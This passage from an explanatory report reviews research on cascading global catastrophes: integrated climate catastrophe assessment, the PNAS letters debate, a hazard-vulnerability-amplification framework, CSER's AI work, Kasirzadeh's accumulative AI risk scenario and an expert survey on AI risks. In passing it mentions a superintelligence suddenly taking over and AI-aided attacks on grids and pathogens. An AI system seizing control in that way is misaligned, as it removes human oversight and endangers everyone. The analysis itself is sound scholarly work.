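These maps show exposure, but not whether a collapse would follow. They do not estimate deaths, and millions of people already live in such heat. Because the population and climate projections are separate, the overlay does not show how many people would move away, change their crops or buy air conditioning. The fragility scores describe 2021, as Kemp and colleagues acknowledge, and a country's politics can change completely in fifty years. Most importantly, the maps contain no causal links. The overlap of heat, instability and nuclear weapons is a good reason to study whether heat or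 instability could lead to the use of those weapons, but it is not evidence that this would happen.

### Integrated catastrophe assessment, step by step

Integrated catastrophe assessment is meant to supply the missing links. Kemp and colleagues suggest several methods rather than a strict procedure, but the methods follow a natural order. Suppose researchers want to know whether harvest failures in two grain-exporting regions could cause a global catastrophe.

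1. **Causal mapping.** The researchers draw a diagram of what affects what. Failed harvests raise prices, high prices encourage export bans, and bans raise prices again. Other links reduce the damage, such as grain reserves. Kemp and colleagues cite one such map of climate change, food insecurity, death, conflict and emigration, which drew on 41 studies.
2. **Expert elicitation.** For links with little data, such as the effect of hunger on the survival of governments, the researchers ask specialists for structured estimates.
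3. **Repurposed models.** The researchers adapt existing models of trade, finance or disease to calculate how a shock would spread through the map.
4. **Stress tests.** They feed standard catastrophe scenarios into the resulting network and look for severe shortages or drastic responses. If different teams use the same scenarios, they can compare their results.
5. **Public deliberation.** The results go to open democratic discussions, in which people decide which risks to accept and what to do about them.

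The third step is already possible in some fields. In *Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure*, Gajewski, Hinge and Denkenberger (2025) modelled how economic failure spreads through world trade. They fitted the model to the recession that followed the 2007–2008 crisis, tested it against other historical examples, and intend it for use in wider assessments of catastrophes such as nuclear war. But the model estimates only financial loss, and a nuclear war would be so much worse than a recession that relationships fitted to the recession might no longer hold.

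The second step may be the weakest, because no expert has observed a modern global collapse. If the important links are based on expert opinion, a sophisticated model will mostly reproduce that opinion in a more precise form. Kemp and colleagues expect only "rough probabilistic guides". They also expect failures to begin in one region and spread, so an assessment needs good regional data before it can reach global conclusions.

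In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios* (2022), Nigel Arnell, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, called such assessments vital but thought Kemp and colleagues had overlooked some studies of high emissions. Joeri Rogelj of Imperial College London pointed out that their paper did not yet provide answers or new data.

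### Four critical letters and the replies

Kemp and colleagues proposed that the IPCC write a special report on catastrophic climate change. Borenstein (2022) brought the proposal to a wide audience in *Chances of climate catastrophe are ignored, scientists say*. *PNAS*, which had published "Climate Endgame", then printed four critical letters between October and December 2022. The critics all accepted that extreme climate risks deserve study, but disagreed with Kemp and colleagues about how much attention these risks already receive and how to study them.

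Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, objected that climate research already relies too heavily on implausible scenarios. The highest-emission scenarios accounted for about half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. They also rejected SSP3-7.0, the scenario behind the figure of 2 billion people, because it assumes the world will still rely heavily on coal in 2100 and have no climate policy. A more plausible high scenario gives 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. For that range they cited losses of about 2% to 15% of world output, with most countries still much richer than today.

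*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) accepted that emissions as high as those in SSP3-7.0 appear unlikely, but argued that the same temperatures could still occur if the Earth responded more strongly than expected or if emissions continued for longer. The figure of 2 billion therefore remains possible, but as a bad case rather than an expected one. The reply's stronger point was that a count of high-emission scenarios does not measure research on catastrophe, since a study could assume very high emissions and examine only crop yields. Economic projections do not settle the matter either, because a projection based on ordinary growth is of little use for assessing a collapse.

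Kemp and colleagues also argued that catastrophe does not require high warming. It could arise at any of five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, climate impacts, the fragility of societies, and human responses. If each layer had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the layers were independent, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere would be:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

The 99% figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that failure at one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. But high emissions would not kill hundreds of millions of people unless something else also went wrong. If a catastrophe required failures at two or more layers, the same assumptions would give a probability of about 0.1%. Kemp and colleagues note that the layers are not independent. If failure at one layer makes failure at the others more likely, while each still has a 1% chance of failing overall,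 the chance of at least one failure falls below 5%, but the chance that several fail together rises.

The dispute was also political. Burgess and colleagues warned that fear of catastrophe can justify terrible policies, citing the forced sterilisations and abortions that followed predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s. Kemp and colleagues replied that research on nuclear winter had helped popular disarmament movements, and that false reassurance is dangerous too. Both sides have real examples, so knowledge of extreme risks does not seem to lead to one kind of politics.

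Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, worried that the agenda might make people feel hopeless and stop acting. They preferred to support practical work in communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people. In *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) welcomed the community work as a complement and found no strong evidence that discussing extreme risks causes fatalism. Reviews of hopeful and fearful messages had mixed results, so they don't rule out harm to some audiences either.

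Kelman, a disaster researcher at University College London, argued in *Connecting disciplines and decades* (2022) that older work had already covered much of this ground, including Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of "normal accidents" in complex technologies. He also pointed to research suggesting that everyday disasters tend to do more cumulative harm to people than rare catastrophes. In *Reply to Kelman* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues acknowledged the history but said that few of the older works considered human extinction. Kelman had also called their use of "tipping points" (thresholds beyond which a system changes abruptly) uncritical, and they defended it.

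In the last letter, *Designing extreme climate change scenarios for anticipatory governance* (Ruhl and Craig, 2022), two American law professors proposed an independent government science body to assess extreme risks. *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) conceded that the IPCC is slow and that its need for consensus makes extreme risks hard to assess, but argued that a body tied to one government would lack international legitimacy. Kemp and colleagues also rejected developing drastic policies, such as forced relocation, without democratic consent, because such policies are partly a matter of values, which they argued experts cannot settle alone.

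### A framework for any hazard

Arnscheidt and colleagues apply a similar approach to the whole "global system", meaning the worldwide network of economic, social, political and cultural relations, together with the materials that people extract and move. The four components of their framework are hazards, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk.

Hazards can come from outside the system, like asteroids, or from within it, like climate change, nuclear weapons and AI. Vulnerability is a property of the system, while amplification is a process that begins once a hazard strikes and causes far more damage than the hazard's direct impact. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The grounded ship was the hazard, world trade's reliance on one canal was a vulnerability, and the spread of delays to distant businesses was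 amplification. The amplification stopped well short of a catastrophe because crews refloated the ship within a week.

Arnscheidt and colleagues picture the world as a ball resting in a valley. The ball rolls back after a small push, but a larger one sends it over a hill into another valley, which represents a global catastrophe. The push is the hazard, and the roll down the far side is amplification. Vulnerability depends on how shallow the first valley is, how steep the far slope is, and how bad things are at the bottom. They call this picture vastly oversimplified and note that damage can also grow without passing any tipping point.

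Exposure is no longer a separate component of the framework. In a pandemic, air travel can turn local exposure into global exposure, so the air network counts as part of the world's vulnerability.

Latent risk is dormant under present conditions and becomes active under others. Termination shock is an example, since the danger would remain dormant until the spraying stopped. Arnscheidt and colleagues are most concerned about the period after a collapse. Survivors might be unable to rebuild an industrial economy because earlier generations had used up most of the easily accessible fossil fuels. Isolated groups might also become too small to cooperate effectively and then die out. These are possible answers to Bostrom's question of why humanity would fail to recover. However, the researchers call all reasoning about such a world speculative and say it is unclear whether recovery would be possible.

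The framework takes its idea of latent risk partly from "Climate Endgame", where the main example is a climate too damaged for humanity to recover from a nuclear war. It also keeps the focus on worst cases and uses the lower, 10% threshold as a reference point. Kemp co-wrote both papers. The main change is that any hazard can start the chain, not only climate change, and the failure of any critical system can make recovery harder. The framework also treats human responses as one form of amplification rather than separately.

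### Three trends said to increase vulnerability

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that three trends have made the world more vulnerable to catastrophe, although each has brought large benefits.

| Trend | Example | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| More connection | Yearly air passengers rose from 2 billion to 4 billion between 2000 and 2019 | Places with a surplus can help places with a shortage | Failures and diseases spread faster |
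| Less diversity | A few crops, companies and countries dominate food production | Higher output in normal conditions | Fewer alternatives if a crop or supplier fails |
| More dependence on technology | Most people rely on industrial farming to survive | Much higher crop yields | Far greater harm if the technology fails, especially if people have lost older methods |

The examples show that the trends exist, but they do not measure how much the trends have raised the probability of a global catastrophe, or whether the protection from wealth and technology outweighs the added danger. Arnscheidt and colleagues "suggest" that the trends increase both the likelihood and the severity of the worst outcomes, and that tentative wording fits the evidence.

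Their explanation for the trends is more persuasive. A company that closes a spare factory keeps the savings, while other people bear most of the harm from a later shortage. Governments can counter this incentive by paying for backups, dividing infrastructure into sections that can run separately, and preserving different ways to respond to a shock.

### Limits of the framework

Arnscheidt and colleagues produced no new data and state that their framework is not a complete causal model. Analysts can use it to ask whether a pandemic could disrupt food supplies, but not to estimate how likely that is. The components also overlap. A greater potential for amplification counts as greater vulnerability, and the researchers accept that latent risk could be described as hazards and vulnerabilities interacting over time. Scoring the four components and adding them up would therefore count some dangers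 twice. Slow hazards and hazards that trigger one another also fit poorly into a scheme in which a hazard strikes with some probability and damage follows.

Talk of a global system that "generates" risk can hide the people who make the decisions. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge this and partly correct it by noting that 78 companies and state producers account for more than 70% of all carbon dioxide emissions to date, and that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. They attribute hazards both to these organisations and to the incentives they operate under. But the framework has no component for responsibility, so an analyst could complete all four parts without naming anyone who should act differently.

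## 2018 to 2026: AI as a source of cascading failure, and what CSER worked on

Arnscheidt and colleagues are more specific about responsibility when they discuss AI, noting that only a handful of companies lead its development. They attribute the speed of that development largely to economic and geopolitical competition. A company that slows down to test its models falls behind its rivals, while the benefit of greater safety goes to everyone. Each company therefore has a reason to hurry, even if all would prefer a slower pace. The researchers call this an "AI arms race", meaning a real or perceived race for technological superiority that need not be military.

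### AI in the 2025 framework

Competition explains why companies create the hazard. The framework's claim that AI could contribute to a catastrophe before artificial general intelligence arrives depends on amplification. Suppose an AI system helps a small group design a more contagious virus, and air travel, crowded cities and weak hospitals then turn the outbreak into a catastrophe. The group would still have to succeed in the laboratory, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* cautions that AI's help with an information task does not show that someone could carry out the practical work.

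Arnscheidt and colleagues also expect AI to increase vulnerability by making people more dependent on the technologies that produce their food. But their argument about amplification before general intelligence is one sentence long and relies on other people's publications.

They apply the concepts of systemic risk to AI without carrying out the integrated catastrophe assessment that Kemp and colleagues had proposed for climate change. They do not map the causal links between an AI failure and a societal collapse, ask experts how strong each link is, or run stress tests. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), of the German Informatics Society, also borrow the concepts in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They trace environmental harm from structural conditions, such as weak regulation, through amplifying mechanisms, such as the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency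 makes an activity cheaper and people then do more of it. They illustrate the scheme with case studies of farming, oil and gas, and waste management, each based on only two expert interviews, and do not use the case studies to estimate how common the harms are.

### How far systemic thinking shaped CSER's AI work

CSER divides the catastrophic dangers of advanced AI into accidents and misuse, and adds that competition to develop it first could be as destabilising as an arms race. This division is based on what could go wrong with the technology, whereas a systemic analysis would give equal weight to the condition of the society that an accident or attack hits. Some of the centre's AI projects take this systemic approach, while others are only compatible with it.

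The systemic view is clearest in work on farming. AIhub's *Considering the risks of using AI to help grow our food* (2022) reported on a paper by Asaf Tzachor, Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER and two agricultural researchers. The paper's title includes the phrase "systemic understanding of risks". The five expected commercial farmers to rely increasingly on a few machine-learning platforms, so that a single attack could affect huge areas of cropland. If the same algorithms fertilised vast fields of genetically identical plants, a model error or a badly calibrated sensor could also accidentally cause over-fertilisation everywhere, damaging the soil and making crops fail. The researchers recommended first testing new systems at closely supervised sites, where a failure would do little harm.

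*Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke et al., 2021) also states the systemic view directly. Maas, who co-authored the 2018 Copenhagen paper and had since moved to Cambridge, led this submission of evidence to the British government on behalf of CSER. It cites both 2018 papers and urges officials to study vulnerabilities, critical systems and spread mechanisms as well as hazards, but its advice on AI is in a separate list. It recommends that developers make safety claims that others can verify, especially for AI in critical national infrastructure. It also recommends that the government track AI research and the effects of deployed systems, and assess risks better when buying military AI. These measures could prevent failures or reveal them early, but they would do little to maintain food and water supplies after a failure.

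Some of CSER's AI work is less closely connected to cascading risk. According to the University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, CSER's expertise in structured expert elicitation led to the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which surveys security threats from AI and proposes ways to reduce them. Avin co-wrote both this report and that year's classification of global catastrophic risks. An AI-aided attack fits easily into that classification, but someone could study such attacks without any interest in cascades.

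The same applies to Maas's 2023 work on military AI, to research on AI races by Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, and to a 2024 report on computing power by Girish Sastry and colleagues, who included Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make, so governments can use access to chips to control AI development. This concentration is also a systemic weakness, because the loss of one supplier would affect almost everyone.

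Arnscheidt and colleagues cite all of this work except the report on malicious use. They use the study of computing power as an example of a "leverage point", a place where a small intervention could have a large effect. These citations show that the 2025 framework drew on existing AI research, but not that systemic thinking inspired that research.

At least one leading AI researcher has since changed centres. Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's executive director when AIhub quoted him in 2022, but by 2025 he gave his affiliation as Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which CSER had helped to launch.

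### Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm"

A much fuller argument that AI could gradually cause a collapse came from outside CSER, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). The paper contrasts "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller AI-driven harms weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thanks Maas for feedback but does not cite the two 2018 papers or "Climate Endgame".

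The two routes differ in how the damage spreads. A superintelligence could reach into every part of society and become more powerful with each resource it acquired. Ordinary AI systems affect particular areas, such as labour markets or elections, and society may partly recover between harms. The danger comes from harms that reinforce one another. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further.

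Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a scenario set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs.

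An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts affect billions of people, and unstable financial markets collapse. Riots follow, and people who no longer trust official information resist efforts to restore order. AI systems in health care and communications begin to fail as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

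The scenario shows how distrust or poverty could make a blackout more dangerous, but not that a modest shock would be enough, because a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be an enormous shock even to a healthy society. A better test would be to ask how much less damage the same attack would do in a world without the earlier harms. The scenario also requires several extreme trends to continue until 2040 without voters, courts or governments effectively correcting them.

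Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Bostrom's question of why recovery would fail therefore remains unanswered.

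Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and proposes monitoring for early warning signs and building computer simulations. But the paper leaves locating the critical thresholds to later work. Until they are located, an observer could not tell a society close to collapse from one with many serious but manageable problems. Kasirzadeh concludes that there is no inherent reason to consider the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one. Even if that is right, both routes could be very unlikely.

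### From a farming fault to a food crisis

A narrower example makes it easier to see which parts of such an argument have supporting evidence. Suppose farms and transport companies in several grain-exporting countries rely on the same AI supplier. A faulty update causes the system to miscalculate fertiliser doses and misdirect lorries. Harvests fall, deliveries arrive late, and governments ban exports to protect their own citizens.

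| Link in the chain | Observed or assumed? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Many farms and transport companies depend on one AI system | Assumed | Tzachor and his co-authors expected reliance on a few platforms |
| One fault damages harvests and deliveries in several countries in the same season | Assumed | Known attacks, such as the one on the meat processor JBS in 2021, hit single companies |
| The disruption causes shortages in other countries | Observed with other causes | A chip shortage in Asia led to a shortage of new cars in the United States |
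| Governments restrict exports and prices rise further | Observed | Arnscheidt and colleagues describe this as the usual effect |
| High food prices contribute to unrest | Observed | Riots broke out in many countries during the price rises of 2007–2008 |
| Hunger and unrest lead to a lasting collapse that kills 10% of humanity | Assumed | No modern precedent |

The middle of the chain is the best supported, because food crises with other causes have followed the same course. The first and last links, which make this an AI catastrophe, are assumptions.

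The first link requires more than a shared software library. TensorFlow and PyTorch, the platforms that the farming researchers named, are libraries on which developers build many different models, so two farms that use the same library would not necessarily make the same mistake. The danger would be much greater if thousands of farms took instructions from one company's model and the company updated it for all of them at once.

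Several buffers could prevent the last link. Governments can release grain reserves, and farmers can slaughter animals early, which leaves more grain for people. Harvests in the northern and southern hemispheres come at different times of year, so growers elsewhere could plant more once prices rose. These buffers might fail if the fault lasted for several seasons or coincided with a war or a drought. The resulting catastrophe would have several causes, as the systemic account predicts, and it would be hard to say how much of it was due to AI.

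### Shared faults, cascades and containment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, distinguishes common-mode failure, in which one weakness disables several services directly, from propagation, in which the failure of one service causes another to fail. If the faulty update gives a thousand farms the same bad instructions, they suffer a common-mode failure, however large the losses. Propagation begins when those losses cause trouble elsewhere, for example by leading a government to ban exports. Using a variety of AI systems protects against shared faults, while grain stocks and alternative suppliers help stop the damage from spreading.

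The attack on JBS shows that an initial failure need not become a cascade. Criminals forced the world's largest meat processor to halt work at plants in several countries. But other processors kept working, JBS restored its systems within days, and no general food shortage followed. The disruption could have spread to the farms, shops and restaurants linked to JBS, but it ended too soon to affect them much.

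Kasirzadeh and the failure-mode analysis both cite a 2010 modelling study in which failures spread back and forth between two networks that depend on each other. Kasirzadeh uses it to explain how a local failure can overload other components. The failure-mode analysis adds that the result holds for the networks in the model. Interconnection alone does not establish that a failure will spread through a real electricity or food system. That also requires evidence about which parts depend on which, and about the protections in place.

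Containing a crisis depends on systems that the crisis can damage. If communications fail, repair crews cannot coordinate, so communications stay down for longer. A country might have plenty of food, fuel and engineers but be unable to get them to the right places. Safeguards that look separate may also depend on the same network or supplier.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a country has three safeguards against famine: grain reserves, emergency imports and rationing. Each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is:

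0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose all three depend on one communications network, which fails one time in twenty and disables them all. Each safeguard still fails only one time in ten overall, but the chance of losing all three rises to about 0.05, fifty times higher. A government testing each safeguard separately would not notice the difference. Past recoveries are only partly reassuring, because JBS still had working power, banks and communications while it repaired its systems.

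### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used three rounds of the Delphi method in late 2025, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk in their own field, the experts estimated the harm over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

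If governments and companies took no additional measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Competition between developers, the driver that Arnscheidt and colleagues emphasise, came to 16.6%. With practical and affordable safety measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

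These figures depend heavily on the definition of a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (about a thousandth of the world's yearly output), or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore qualify if it cost enough. CSER's usual threshold is much higher, at about 800 million deaths.

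In the University of Queensland press release *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, summarised the result as at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. The definition of "catastrophic" appears further down, but a reader who knew only CSER's threshold for catastrophe could badly misread the summary.

Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The threshold explains part of this gap, and who was asked probably explains some of the rest. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

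The 24 risks also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Adding the probabilities, as in Bostrom's simple formula, would give at least 210%, but a probability cannot exceed 100%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

Expert elicitation is one step in an integrated catastrophe assessment, but this survey did not cover the links between risks. The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They rated agriculture lower, typically two or three out of five, and Saeri and colleagues describe it as a sector that uses less AI. A cascade is therefore less likely to start on farms in the next few years. A failure in banking or communications could still reach farms by cutting off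 credit, fuel or transport, but the experts rated each sector separately, so their answers do not show how likely that is.
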